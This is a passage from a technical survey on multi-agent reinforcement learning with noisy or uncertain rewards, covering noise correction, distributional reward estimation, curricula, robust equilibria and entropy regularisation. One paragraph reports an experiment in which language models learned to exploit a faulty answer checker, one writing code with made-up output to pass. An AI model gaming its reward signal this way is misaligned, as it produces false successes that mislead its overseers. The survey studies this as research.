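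Most of the later research on trained adversaries is about uncertainty in something other than rewards. In *UACER*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study one agent and one adversary, and argue that training becomes unstable when the adversary keeps learning. To stabilize it, they train several critics in parallel, which makes the Q-value estimates less variable. R-MADDPG adds one learning adversary per agent, though its squared-error loss probably keeps these adversaries fairly steady. For one type of uncertainty set, Qu and colleagues train a network to solve the dual of nature's problem instead of training an adversary. Kardeş and colleagues similarly use duality to remove the minimum over nature's choices when the game is known.

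Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers often evaluate robust methods in one-off environments that may suit the proposed algorithm. Their benchmark, *Robust Gymnasium*, has more than 60 tasks, including 12 in which several agents jointly control a simulated robot. It separates errors in the reward an agent observes from changes in the environment's true reward function, and random disturbances from adversarial ones. The R-MADDPG experiments cover only random errors in observed rewards.

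## Estimating the reward noise and raising it gradually

R-MADDPG probably helped agents learn from noisy rewards by averaging out the noise. Two other approaches deal with noisy training rewards more directly. One estimates the distribution of rewards and trains the agents on a less noisy reward signal. The other, curriculum learning, starts with little noise and adds more as the agents improve. How well either works depends on whether the noise averages to zero.

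### Random noise and consistent bias

Suppose the partner in the risky/safe game always plays risky, so the true reward is 10 for playing risky and 7 for playing safe. An agent that doesn't know these rewards tries each action several times and picks the one with the higher average observed reward. Each reward it observes contains independent, normally distributed noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 6. A second agent faces the same noise, but its sensor also adds 4 to every reward for playing safe. The table gives the chance that each agent picks the wrong action.

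| Tries per action | Random noise only | Random noise plus a bias of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24% | 59% |
| 25 | 4% | 72% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 88% |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | 99.99% |

More data helps the first agent, but it moves the second agent's averages toward 10 for risky and 11 for safe, which is the wrong order. A bias below 3 would have done no lasting harm, because the averages would eventually have settled in the right order.

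Averaging also requires independent errors. If a sensor's error depends on the temperature, 100 readings from one hot day share the same error, and so does their average. An adversary can make all the errors have the same sign, and defending against this requires the methods designed for tampered datasets.

An agent can remove a bias if it knows how often each error occurs. For two reward levels, $r_+$ and $r_-$, with error probabilities $e_+$ (high becomes low) and $e_-$ (low becomes high), Wang and colleagues replace each observed reward with a surrogate:

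$$\hat r(r_+)=\frac{(1-e_-)\,r_+-e_+\,r_-}{1-e_+-e_-},\qquad \hat r(r_-)=\frac{(1-e_+)\,r_--e_-\,r_+}{1-e_+-e_-}.$$

If the reward is either 1 or 0 and both error rates are 0.2, the agent counts an observed 1 as 4/3 and an observed 0 as −1/3. When the true reward is 1, the surrogate reward averages 0.8 × 4/3 − 0.2 × 1/3 = 1. The correction removes the bias, but it also spreads the rewards further apart, multiplying their variance by 2.8 in this example. *Reducing Variance Caused by Communication in Decentralized Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* proves that the same trade-off holds with several agents. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) applies a correction of this kind to a single agent whose rewards come from an automated judge.

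Someone still has to supply or estimate the error rates. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* estimates unknown perturbations during training. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt and colleagues show why some assumption is always necessary. In their example, a robot observes a high reward whenever it stands in the shower. That reward may be false, but the reward for baking cakes may be the false one instead, and the robot can't tell which from its observations.

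### Predicting a reward distribution for every action

Hu, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Reward Estimation for Effective Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace noisy rewards to two sources. One is natural disturbance, such as sensor noise. The other is mutual interaction, in which an agent that repeats an action in the same situation can earn different rewards because the other agents act differently. In the risky/safe game, for example, playing risky earns 10 or 8 depending on the partner's action.

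DRE-MARL, the method Hu and colleagues propose, gives each agent a network that predicts the reward for every available action from the agent's own observation. Each prediction is a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation. Training maximizes the likelihood of the observed rewards under these distributions, with penalties for large standard deviations and for variance among the predicted means. The network treats the other agents as part of the environment. A version that predicted rewards for joint actions did worse, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the huge number of action combinations.

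After taking action $k$ and observing the reward $r_k$, the agent fills in the rewards for the other actions with their predicted means $\hat\mu_a$. The critic then learns from an average weighted by the agent's policy:

$$\bar R=\pi(k\mid o)\,r_k+\sum_{a\ne k}\pi(a\mid o)\,\hat\mu_a.$$

Suppose an agent plays risky and safe equally often, and noise raises its reward for playing risky from 10 to 16. If it correctly predicts 7 for safe, the critic receives the average, 11.5, instead of the correct 8.5, so the error falls from 6 to 3. With five equally likely actions, only a fifth of the error would reach the critic. But an agent that chooses an action 95% of the time passes on 95% of that action's noise, so the benefit shrinks as the policy settles on one action. In the version used for the main results, the actor's update still uses the observed reward $r_k$, so only the critic's update uses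 the less noisy reward.

Hu and colleagues tested DRE-MARL on three cooperative tasks in particle worlds, with between two and ten agents. They compared it with five standard methods and with a simpler network that predicts a single reward instead of a distribution. On a combined scale from 0 to 10, DRE-MARL scored 9.8, while the single-value network and MADDPG both scored 9.1.

These scores are weak evidence about the effect of random noise. As printed, the formula for natural disturbance multiplies the true reward by 1.05 and adds noise with a standard deviation of only 0.05. Multiplying every reward by the same number does not change which policy is best. In navigation with three agents, DRE-MARL's score went from −154 to −161, about what the multiplication alone would produce.

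The setting meant to represent mutual interaction adds a nearly fixed bonus to each action, equal to the action's number in the list of moves, so it is a consistent bias that doesn't depend on what the other agents do. The main scores include this bonus, so agents can do well by collecting it. A supplementary experiment is more informative because it trained agents with the bonus and tested them without it. Scores closer to zero are better.

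| Method | Navigation, 3 agents | Navigation, 10 agents | Reference, 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRE-MARL, actor uses the observed reward | −403 | −9,283 | −5,663 |
| DRE-MARL, actor uses an average | −230 | −8,491 | −1,361 |
| Single-value prediction | −367 | −9,241 | −2,213 |
| MADDPG | −429 | −8,693 | −1,635 |
| QMIX | −671 | −14,964 | −1,128 |

(In the reference task, only an agent's partner knows which landmark the agent should reach. QMIX combines the agents' Q-functions into one for the team, and it received team rewards here while the other methods received individual ones.)

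The version of DRE-MARL that did best with the bonus present did badly once it was gone, because a network that accurately predicts observed rewards also predicts their bias. The second version avoids much of this problem because its actor uses the average predicted reward over all agents and all actions. That average includes every action's bonus regardless of which action the agent took, so the bonus no longer favours any action.

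But the average also hides real differences between the actions' immediate rewards. In the risky/safe game, the actor would receive about the same reward for either action, so it would learn nothing. Averaging probably works in navigation because a move affects the reward mainly through the agent's later positions.

### Splitting a team's noisy reward

In many cooperative tasks, the whole team shares one reward. Geng, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Noise Distribution Decomposition based Multi-Agent Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, model the distribution of this reward as a mixture of normal distributions, one for each agent:

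$$\hat P(r)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\mathcal N(r;\mu_i,\sigma_i^2),\qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1.$$

In NDD, each agent's network predicts $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ from the agent's observation and action, and training also adjusts the weights $w_i$. The training loss is the squared difference between the predicted and observed distributions, plus one penalty for means that differ between agents and another for unequal weights. Each agent then learns from its own component using distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the whole distribution of returns instead of only the mean. Because this takes a lot of data, NDD also trains a diffusion model to generate extra reward samples.

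A mixture with enough components can approximate almost any noise, but here the number of components equals the number of agents, so a team of two gets only two. The components also need not correspond to what each agent contributed. When Geng and colleagues split plain Gaussian noise centred on zero into three parts, the parts had means of 5.4, −0.5 and −4.4, so an agent that learned from the first part would get credit without having contributed anything.

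The penalty on differing means limits this problem. In the one task where Geng and colleagues tested NDD without the penalty, it did worse than MAPPO, the standard method it builds on. But if the penalty makes the means nearly equal, every agent learns from roughly the team's average reward. Much of NDD's advantage may then come from smoothing the reward instead of dividing it fairly.

Geng and colleagues also argue that an agent cannot lower the team's expected return by raising its own. That is true if the weights stay constant, but their theorem lets the weights change between steps. Suppose an agent's weight is 0.9 at the first step and 0.1 at the second, and it gives up a reward of 1 at the first step for a reward of 2 at the second. Ignoring discounting, its own return rises from 1 to 2, but its weighted contribution to the team's return falls from 0.9 to 0.2.

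The experiments used five types of zero-mean noise in five particle-world tasks and ten StarCraft battles. NDD scored higher than MAPPO in 21 of the 25 particle-world comparisons and 46 of the 50 in StarCraft. The table shows some results for Gaussian noise.

| Task | MAPPO with noise | NDD with noise | MAPPO without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary (particle world) | −8.23 | −1.47 | −2.39 |
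| Spread (particle world) | −93.58 | −94.94 | −91.64 |
| Reference (particle world) | −40.65 | −36.33 | −36.14 |
| 3 marines (StarCraft) | 8.27 | 11.64 | 12.11 |
| 8 marines (StarCraft) | 0.42 | 0.48 | 4.98 |

This is better evidence about random noise than the DRE-MARL experiments provide, but it doesn't show how much of NDD's advantage comes from handling noise. With another type of noise, NDD scored 10.90 in the eight-marine battle, more than twice what MAPPO scored without any noise, so some of the advantage must come from something else. Running NDD on clean rewards would have shown how much, but the published results don't include that test.

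The most complex noise also produced strange scores. In one StarCraft battle, VDN, which adds up the agents' Q-values, scored −17.70 with this noise and about zero with the other four types. Noise that averages to zero should not shift a score so far. This noise may have had a negative mean in practice, and the published scores for some methods may include the noise itself.

NDD can also make agents cautious by giving more weight to the lower part of the predicted distribution. Planning for only the worst tenth of outcomes never gave the best average score in 15 tests. That makes sense for measurement noise, because readings can vary widely even when the action itself isn't risky.

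### Raising the noise in steps

Agrawal and colleagues leave the rewards as they are and change the order of training. Starting from R-MADDPG, they use the following schedule:

1. Train without noise until the agents succeed at the task.
2. Raise the noise by a fixed amount.
3. Continue training the same agents until they succeed again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the agents can no longer learn the task.

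Skills learned in easy conditions are meant to reduce the exploration needed in harder ones. The noise can affect rewards, the states agents observe, or the actions they carry out. It is always centred on the true value, so the experiments contain no consistent bias. The table gives the highest noise level at which training still worked. The levels for rewards, states and actions use different scales.

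| Task and type of noise | Without a curriculum | With a curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation, rewards | 9 | 47 |
| Cooperative navigation, states | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Cooperative navigation, actions | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Keep-away, rewards | 40 | 43 |
| Keep-away, states | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Keep-away, actions | 2.0 | 3.1 |

The increase from 9 to 47 shows that noisy rewards did not destroy a good policy, not that agents could learn one from them. Averaging out noise five times as large takes about 27 times as many samples, but these agents had already learned the task from clean rewards in step 1. A trained agent doesn't need rewards, so the policy from step 1 would succeed at any level of reward noise if training stopped there. Anyone who has clean rewards for step 1 could also keep using them for the rest of training.

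This objection does not apply to noise in states and actions, which agents still face when deployed. Training with that noise can teach them to cope with it, so the curriculum has a clearer purpose there.

Agrawal and colleagues define the problem for noise in rewards, states, actions and transitions together, but their transitions were always deterministic. They combined at most two kinds of noise because, with three, learning became difficult and the agents less robust. With two kinds, the schedule raises each in turn. For state and action noise, it also skips ahead if the agents already succeed at higher levels. In cooperative navigation, agents reached a reward noise of 29 together with a state noise of 0.7, each lower than with that kind of noise alone. With action noise, they reached a reward noise of 50, slightly higher than the 47 without it, so small differences between these levels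 probably mean little.

### What newer work adds

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared DRE-MARL, NDD and curriculum learning on the same noisy rewards. Some recent work on cooperative agents, such as Li (2026) in *SIGMA*, deals with noisy observations instead. But several papers examine when averaging works.

A shared reward becomes noisier as the team grows, because each agent's reward also depends on the luck of all the others. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) compares the shared reward with an estimate of one agent's own contribution. The estimate had 0.41 times the noise of the shared reward with three agents and 0.09 times with nine. In 24 of 30 comparisons in teams of nine, agents trained on a less noisy signal did better than copies trained on the shared reward. With three agents, however, all of the paper's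 predictions about training failed.

Noise from other agents also changes as they learn, which makes old data misleading for a reward estimator. Ganguly and colleagues show that a partner's learning can act as noise that destabilises cooperation. If the partner in the risky/safe game plays risky 90% of the time, playing risky earns 9.8 on average. If the partner later plays risky only 10% of the time, it earns 8.2, and an average over both periods does not match the expected reward in either.

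Averaging can fail even when noise is symmetric if extreme values are common enough. Cauchy noise, for example, has no mean, and the average of 1,000 samples varies as much as a single sample. *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds such noise to the rewards of pairs of language models that answer maths problems, criticise each other's answers and revise their own. The standard training method, GRPO, subtracts the batch's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The new method replaces the average with a more robust estimate. It splits the batch into blocks, estimates the centre of each while giving outliers less weight, and takes the median of these estimates.

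Suppose four of eight answers are right and earn 1. Three wrong answers earn 0, and noise gives the other wrong answer 100. The average is 13, so GRPO discourages the right answers as well as the three that earned 0. Subtracting the median, which is 1, instead of the average stops it from discouraging the right answers. But the method as printed still divides by the standard deviation, which the outlier raises from 0.5 to about 33. This shrinks the gap between right and ordinary wrong answers from 2 to 0.03, and the wrong answer that earned 100 still gets the most encouragement.

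The measured gains are uneven. On the competition test AMC23, the smallest model scored 30% before training, 22.5% after ordinary training with noise and 32.5% with the new method. The 10-point gain over ordinary training probably amounts to four questions, since all but one of the AMC23 scores are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a 40-question test. On a test with 500 questions, the gains ranged from zero to 1.6 points. The theoretical error bound assumes that the noise has a mean, so it does not cover true Cauchy noise.

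The clearest recent comparison of random noise with consistent bias comes from experiments on single language models. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on arithmetic and controlled the mistakes of the program that checked their answers. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final result. Consistently rejecting right answers in a particular format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid that format.

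Consistently accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close, nearly every wrong answer passed by about step 50, and progress stalled. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", one model learned to write code with made-up output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The error rate at the start did not predict the harm, since accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer caused fewer errors at first than accepting them on both sides but led to worse results.

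A fixed table of error rates cannot describe mistakes like these, because the rates change as the model learns to exploit them. The surrogate correction would therefore fail even if its error rates were correct at the start. Occasional reliable rewards helped more. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker at one step in ten, training largely recovered from the errors that had made it stall. To prevent the collapse, they had to use it at every second step.

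## Regularisation as protection against uncertain rewards

Noise estimation helps when rewards are wrong during training. If the reward may change at deployment, agents still have to plan for a worst case. That is harder when errors are linked, because the worst case then depends on the agents' whole policies. McMahan and colleagues found a way to avoid computing the worst case directly. They proved that a robust Nash equilibrium under s-rectangular reward uncertainty is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of a second game, in which the rewards are known but each agent receives a penalty that depends on the policies.

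Adding such a penalty to an objective is called regularisation. Many reinforcement learning programs already do this, usually to keep agents exploring, so the result suggests these programs may already have some protection against reward errors.

### Replacing nature with a penalty

The penalty is a support function. For a set $\mathcal X$ of vectors, the support function is

$$\sigma_{\mathcal X}(y)=\max_{x\in\mathcal X}\ \sum_{\mathbf a}x(\mathbf a)\,y(\mathbf a).$$

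The support function $\sigma_{\mathcal X}(y)$ is how far the set $\mathcal X$ extends in the direction of $y$, multiplied by the length of $y$. If $\mathcal X$ is the set of all vectors of length up to 0.5, it extends 0.5 in every direction, so $\sigma_{\mathcal X}(y)$ is half the length of $y$.

For a one-shot game, the earlier formula for robust value as nominal value minus a penalty follows in a few lines, with $\mathcal R_i$ again the set of possible errors in agent $i$'s rewards:

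$$\begin{aligned}\bar V_i^\pi&=\min_{x\in\mathcal R_i}\sum_{\mathbf a}\pi(\mathbf a)\big[r_i^*(\mathbf a)+x(\mathbf a)\big]\\&=\sum_{\mathbf a}\pi(\mathbf a)\,r_i^*(\mathbf a)+\min_{x\in\mathcal R_i}\sum_{\mathbf a}\pi(\mathbf a)\,x(\mathbf a)\\&=\sum_{\mathbf a}\pi(\mathbf a)\,r_i^*(\mathbf a)-\max_{x\in\mathcal R_i}\sum_{\mathbf a}\big(-\pi(\mathbf a)\big)\,x(\mathbf a)\\&=\sum_{\mathbf a}\pi(\mathbf a)\,r_i^*(\mathbf a)-\sigma_{\mathcal R_i}(-\pi).\end{aligned}$$

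The second line takes the nominal reward out of the minimum, because nature cannot change it. The third rewrites the minimum as minus the maximum of the negated quantity. The last line applies the definition of the support function.

Each agent's robust value equals its penalised value for every set of policies, so a change of policy raises or lowers both by the same amount. The two games therefore have the same equilibria and the same Nash gaps, so an approximate solution of the penalised game is an equally good approximate solution of the robust one.

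Backward induction extends the result to Markov games with a fixed number of steps. At the last step, each state is a one-shot game, and the equality above applies. Now suppose the robust and penalised values agree from step $h+1$ onwards. Because the set is s-rectangular, nature can do its worst in each state separately. The robust value at step $h$ is then

$$\bar V_{i,h}^\pi(s)=\sum_{\mathbf a}\pi(\mathbf a\mid s)\Big[r_i^*(s,\mathbf a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\mathbf a)\,\bar V_{i,h+1}^\pi(s')\Big]-\sigma_{\mathcal R_i(s)}\big(-\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

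The penalised value satisfies the same equation, so the two values agree at step $h$ and, by induction, at every step. This reasoning also gives a planning algorithm that starts at the last step, finds an equilibrium of the penalised one-shot game in each state, and uses the resulting values one step earlier. The argument fails if errors are linked across states.

McMahan and colleagues have a similar result for uncertain transitions. The penalty must then also depend on the values of later states, because a change in transitions hurts an agent only if some next states are worse than others.

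### Why linked errors lead to mixing

*Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), the single-agent forerunner of this result, shows that if the errors in a state form a ball of radius $\alpha$, the penalty is $\alpha$ times the length of the vector of action probabilities. That vector is longest when the agent always plays the same action and shortest when it plays all actions equally often, so the penalty favours mixing.

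Suppose the other agents' policies are fixed, and an agent has two actions with nominal rewards of 1 and 0.8. The two errors together have a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, meaning that their squares add up to at most 0.25. Either reward can be wrong by the full 0.5, but only if the other is exactly right. An agent that plays the first action with probability $p$ guarantees itself

$$p+0.8\,(1-p)-0.5\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}.$$

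Setting the derivative to zero gives $p\approx0.65$.

| Policy | Nominal reward | Penalty | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| First action 65% of the time | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Each action half the time | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Always the second action | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The worst perturbation for the 65% policy lowers the first reward by 0.44 and the second by 0.24, so that both actions earn 0.56. Every policy then earns 0.56, so no policy can guarantee more. Robustness lowers the nominal reward by 0.07, from 1 to 0.93.

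Mixing is worthwhile only if the limit on the errors exceeds 0.2, the gap between the nominal rewards. At or below 0.2, the agent does best to play the first action every time. As the limit grows, the best policy approaches an even split.

The shape of the set matters as much as its size:

| Limit on the two errors | Plays the first action | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Each is at most 0.5 | 100% | 0.50 |
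| Their Euclidean length is at most 0.5 | 65% | 0.56 |
| Their sizes add up to at most 0.5 | 50% | 0.65 |

In the first row, the errors are independent and equal in size, so they do not affect behaviour. The guarantee increases down the table partly because each set lies inside the one above it. But only the second and third sets link the errors, and only they give the agent a reason to randomise its actions.

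This protection holds only if the rewards are fixed before the agent draws its action. If an attacker could see the chosen action and then lower its reward by 0.5, the 65% policy would guarantee only 0.43, and always playing the first action would guarantee more.

With several agents, each joint action has its own error. If the vector of agent $i$'s errors in a state has Euclidean length at most $\alpha$, the penalty is $\alpha\,\lVert\pi_i\rVert_2\,\lVert\pi_{-i}\rVert_2$, where $\pi_i$ and $\pi_{-i}$ are the probability vectors of the agent and of the others. When an opponent mixes its actions, its probability vector is shorter, so the agent is less cautious. If the opponent in the example split its play evenly between two actions, and the agent's average nominal rewards stayed at 1 and 0.8, the effective error limit $\alpha\,\lVert\pi_{-i}\rVert_2$ would fall from 0.5 to 0.35. The agent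 would then play the first action 72% of the time instead of 65%.

### The uncertainty set behind an entropy bonus

The most common regulariser in reinforcement learning is entropy, which measures how random a policy is:

$$H(\pi_i)=-\sum_{a}\pi_i(a)\log\pi_i(a).$$

The entropy $H(\pi_i)$ of an agent's policy is zero when the agent always plays the same action, and reaches its maximum of $\log A$ when the agent plays all $A$ actions equally often. An entropy bonus adds $\tau H(\pi_i)$ to the agent's objective, where $\tau$ is the weight of the bonus.

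McMahan and colleagues match this bonus to an uncertainty set in which each action's error has its own range, with a lowest value of $-\tau\log\pi_i(a)$ plus a constant. When actions are drawn from $\pi_i$, these lowest errors average to the entropy bonus, $\tau H(\pi_i)$, plus the same constant.

This set depends on the policy. The more often the agent plays an action, the lower the reward that the set allows for it. In the Euclidean example, nature also responds to the policy, but it chooses from a fixed set of rewards. Here the set itself changes with the policy. A designer cannot write down such a set before knowing the policy, and it makes little sense as a description of a sensor or a simulator. For example, the range of possible rewards on an icy road doesn't change because a car plans to use that road less often.

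A fixed set can produce the same bonus if it links the errors. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, derive sets of this kind for a single agent. With one state, and leaving out uniform drops in reward, which have no effect on the choice of policy, the set contains all errors that satisfy

$$\sum_{a}e^{-x(a)/\tau}\le A.$$

The worst-case perturbation is $x(a)=-\tau\log\big(A\,\pi_i(a)\big)$, which lowers the reward for actions the agent plays more often than average and raises it for the rest. The robust value is the nominal value plus $\tau H(\pi_i)-\tau\log A$. In the version for several states, the limit on perturbations applies to an average over the states that the policy visits, so the uncertainty set again depends on the policy. Applying the limit separately in each state keeps the set fixed. In a game, the limit can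 also apply separately to each combination of the other agents' actions.

But this set links the errors in different actions' rewards in a way that few real faults would. With nominal rewards of 1 and 0.8 and an entropy weight of 0.33, the agent plays the first action 65% of the time, as it did with the Euclidean limit. Yet if the first reward falls by 0.2, the second must rise by at least 0.59 for the errors to stay in the set.

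The two penalties also produce different policies when the rewards change. If the second nominal reward is 0.5, the agent with the Euclidean penalty always plays the first action, while the agent with the entropy bonus plays it 82% of the time. The entropy agent gives up 0.09 of nominal reward, yet its guarantee against errors within the Euclidean limit is slightly lower (0.49 against 0.50).

### Why robust zero-sum games are hard to solve

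An equilibrium can still be hard to find after nature is replaced with a penalty. McMahan and colleagues proved that finding a robust Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even in two-player zero-sum games with one state and a separate error range for each reward. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but no known method finds one in polynomial time for the hardest of them, which include computing a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game.

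The idea of the proof is that a zero-sum game with uncertain rewards can encode any general two-player game. Let $A(\mathbf a)$ and $B(\mathbf a)$ be the two players' payoffs in the general game. Build a zero-sum game in which player 1 wins $r(\mathbf a)$ from player 2, with an error of up to $c(\mathbf a)$ in either direction:

$$r(\mathbf a)=\frac{A(\mathbf a)-B(\mathbf a)}2,\qquad c(\mathbf a)=k-\frac{A(\mathbf a)+B(\mathbf a)}2,$$

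where the constant $k$ is large enough to keep every $c(\mathbf a)$ at or above zero. Player 1 plans for $r-c$, which equals $A-k$. Player 2 plans for $-r-c$, which equals $B-k$. Subtracting $k$ from every payoff changes nobody's best action, so the robust equilibria of the zero-sum game are exactly the Nash equilibria of the general one. A fast method for the first problem would therefore solve the second.

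Take a stag hunt in which two players earn 4 each if both hunt stag, a player who hunts hare always earns 2, and a player who hunts stag alone earns 0. With $k=4$, the encoding is:

| Player 1 / player 2 | Player 1 wins from player 2 | Worst case for player 1 | Worst case for player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag / stag | 0 ± 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stag / hare | −1 ± 3 | −4 | −2 |
| Hare / stag | 1 ± 3 | −2 | −4 |
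| Hare / hare | 0 ± 2 | −2 | −2 |

Without the errors, hare is the better action for each player whatever the other does. With them, there are two pure-strategy equilibria, one worth 0 to each player and the other −2. An ordinary zero-sum game cannot have equilibria with different values, but this game can because both players want to avoid uncertain payments, which gives them a common interest.

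*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) addresses a related obstacle in training from human preferences, where a policy competes with a rival policy and the preferences are uncertain. It considers merging the rival and the adversary that picks the preferences into one player, but the minimax theorem, on which standard methods for zero-sum games rely, would then no longer apply. The paper instead solves an easier proxy game and studies how closely it approximates the original. Roch and Wang handle the difficulty by assuming an oracle, a subroutine that returns an equilibrium of any one-shot game.

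### Which uncertainty sets keep the problem easy

McMahan and colleagues then looked for sets that avoid the hardness result. They call an uncertainty set decomposable if the penalty splits into one part for each player:

$$\sigma_{\mathcal R_i}(-\pi)=f_i(\pi_i)+g_i(\pi_{-i}).$$

In a one-shot game, player $i$ cannot affect $g_i(\pi_{-i})$, so this part has no influence on its choice. Player 1 then acts as if it were maximising, and player 2 as if it were minimising, the same quantity:

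$$\sum_{\mathbf a}\pi(\mathbf a)\,r(\mathbf a)-f_1(\pi_1)+f_2(\pi_2).$$

The game is zero-sum again. The support function is convex, so this quantity is concave in player 1's policy and convex in player 2's. The minimax theorem therefore applies, and convex optimisation finds an equilibrium in polynomial time, provided the penalties are easy to compute.

According to McMahan and colleagues' abstract, the $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ balls qualify. An $L_1$ ball limits the total size of the errors, and an $L_\infty$ ball limits the largest one. Working out the penalties shows that whether an $L_1$ ball qualifies depends on which errors it sums together.

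| Limit on player 1's errors | Penalty | Does it split? |
|---|---|---|
| Every error at most $\alpha$ ($L_\infty$) | $\alpha$ | Yes |
| Sizes of all errors add up to at most $\alpha$ ($L_1$) | $\alpha\,\max\pi_1\,\max\pi_2$ | No |
| Euclidean length of all errors at most $\alpha$ | $\alpha\,\lVert\pi_1\rVert_2\,\lVert\pi_2\rVert_2$ | No |
| $L_1$ limit for each opponent action separately | $\alpha\,\max\pi_1$ | Yes |
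| Euclidean limit for each opponent action separately | $\alpha\,\lVert\pi_1\rVert_2$ | Yes |

Here $\max\pi_1$ is the probability of player 1's most likely action. The $L_\infty$ ball qualifies only because its penalty is constant and so does not affect the equilibrium.

The penalty for the $L_1$ ball over all errors isn't a sum of separate parts, one for each player. Suppose each player either always plays one action or splits evenly between two. The penalty is $\alpha$ if neither splits, $\alpha/2$ if one does and $\alpha/4$ if both do. The first split lowers the penalty by $\alpha/2$ and the second by $\alpha/4$, but the two reductions would be equal if the penalty were such a sum. Such a game may still be easy to solve, but this theorem doesn't show it.

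The sets in the last two rows do give players a reason to mix. But a designer who uses them would have to justify the assumption that the errors against one opponent action give no information about the errors against another.

Separate error ranges qualify only if the size of each error is the sum of a part that depends on player 1's action and a part that depends on player 2's. The errors in the stag hunt table don't meet this condition because the table's diagonals have different sums, 0 + 2 and 3 + 3.

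McMahan and colleagues also state the polynomial-time result for zero-sum Markov games, but there it cannot hold for every set that splits within each state unless general two-player games are also easy to solve. A two-step version of the stag hunt shows why. The players choose stag or hare in the first state, and each of the four outcomes leads to its own second state, where the uncertain payment is made and nobody has a choice. The set in each of these second states is an $L_\infty$ ball with a constant penalty, so it splits trivially. But the choice in the first state is the same stag hunt as before, and any other two-player game could take its place. The part $g_i$ now matters because a player's earlier actions help determine which penalties it receives. If the $L_\infty$ ball has the same size in every state and the game has a fixed length, this problem disappears, and so does any effect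 on behaviour.

### What follows for entropy bonuses in deep learning

The equivalence implies only that an exact equilibrium of a game with an entropy bonus is a robust equilibrium for the uncertainty set that matches the bonus. That set may have little to do with the errors that actually occur, and it can be very small. Apart from uniform drops, no action's reward can fall by more than $\tau\log A$, which is about 0.016 for five actions ($A = 5$) and a bonus weight of $\tau = 0.01$.

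Common ways of using the bonus weaken the claim further. Some programs reduce the bonus's weight to zero during training, which shrinks the matching set to the nominal reward. Others add the bonus to the update for the current step but leave it out of the value of future states, so they don't solve the penalised Markov game. And an agent that trains with a mixed policy may always pick its most likely action once deployed. In the example with the Euclidean limit, that would lower its guarantee from 0.56 to 0.50.

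A regulariser in the learning rule does not ensure a mixed policy either. In *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*, Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025) study follow-the-regularised-leader, in which each player picks the policy with the highest total past payoff minus a penalty. They prove that when random shocks keep disturbing the payoffs, every player at some point comes arbitrarily close to always playing one action, in any game and at any noise level. The penalty has less influence as payoffs accumulate, so the result does not directly apply to an entropy bonus that agents receive at every step.

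McMahan and colleagues' paper is purely theoretical. The closest experimental evidence comes from tests of regularised agents under other kinds of change. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) finds that entropy-regularised policies cope well with noise in the actions they carry out, because the entropy bonus steers their most likely path away from constraints. This finding does not show whether they also cope with errors in the reward.

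Ashlag and colleagues compare the usual entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in choosing actions, with one that rewards visiting many different states. In a simulated manipulation task, they trained single agents without obstacles and then placed an obstacle on the best path. Agents with the usual bonus had learned small variations on one path and often got stuck, while those with the state bonus often went around the obstacle. The state bonus was more sensitive to the number of trial runs the agents used to evaluate their policies, and its advantage shrank when they used few.

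They also prove that no penalty that depends only on the policy and the nominal transitions can equal the loss from uncertain transitions. If every reward in a game is zero, changing the transitions cannot alter the return, so the penalty would have to be zero for every policy. An entropy bonus therefore cannot, in general, substitute for robustness to uncertain transitions. Ashlag and colleagues show that it can make the worst outcomes of a risk-averse agent arbitrarily worse.

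*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) contains the most relevant multi-agent test. It compared agents that play a Nash equilibrium, agents with an entropy bonus, and agents that combine the bonus with risk aversion. A risk-averse agent plans as if an adversary could change its partner's policy but would be penalised for doing so. The experiments changed the partners' behaviour but not the rewards.

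In Overcooked, two agents cook and deliver soup in a cramped kitchen. When a fixed action replaced the partner's chosen action 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their original return, while the Nash agents and those with only an entropy bonus kept less than 40%. When agents from different methods that had not trained together were paired, the entropy-only agents again did about as well as the Nash agents. Gonzales and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes from risk aversion, not from the randomness that the entropy bonus adds.

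The stag hunt results show that risk aversion can lower team return. The most risk-averse pairs settled on hare and earned about 20, while the least risk-averse pairs hunted stag and earned about 60. The risk-averse pairs kept more of their return when a partner misbehaved, but a stag-hunting pair could lose two thirds of its return and still earn about 20.

Gonzales and colleagues also prove that, as in Zhang and Mazumdar's version of Q-learning, enough randomness and risk aversion make the equilibrium unique and let it shift only gradually as the estimated payoffs change. A small error in the rewards then causes only a small change in the policy, although the policy can still perform poorly in the worst case.

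## How much data a robust equilibrium needs

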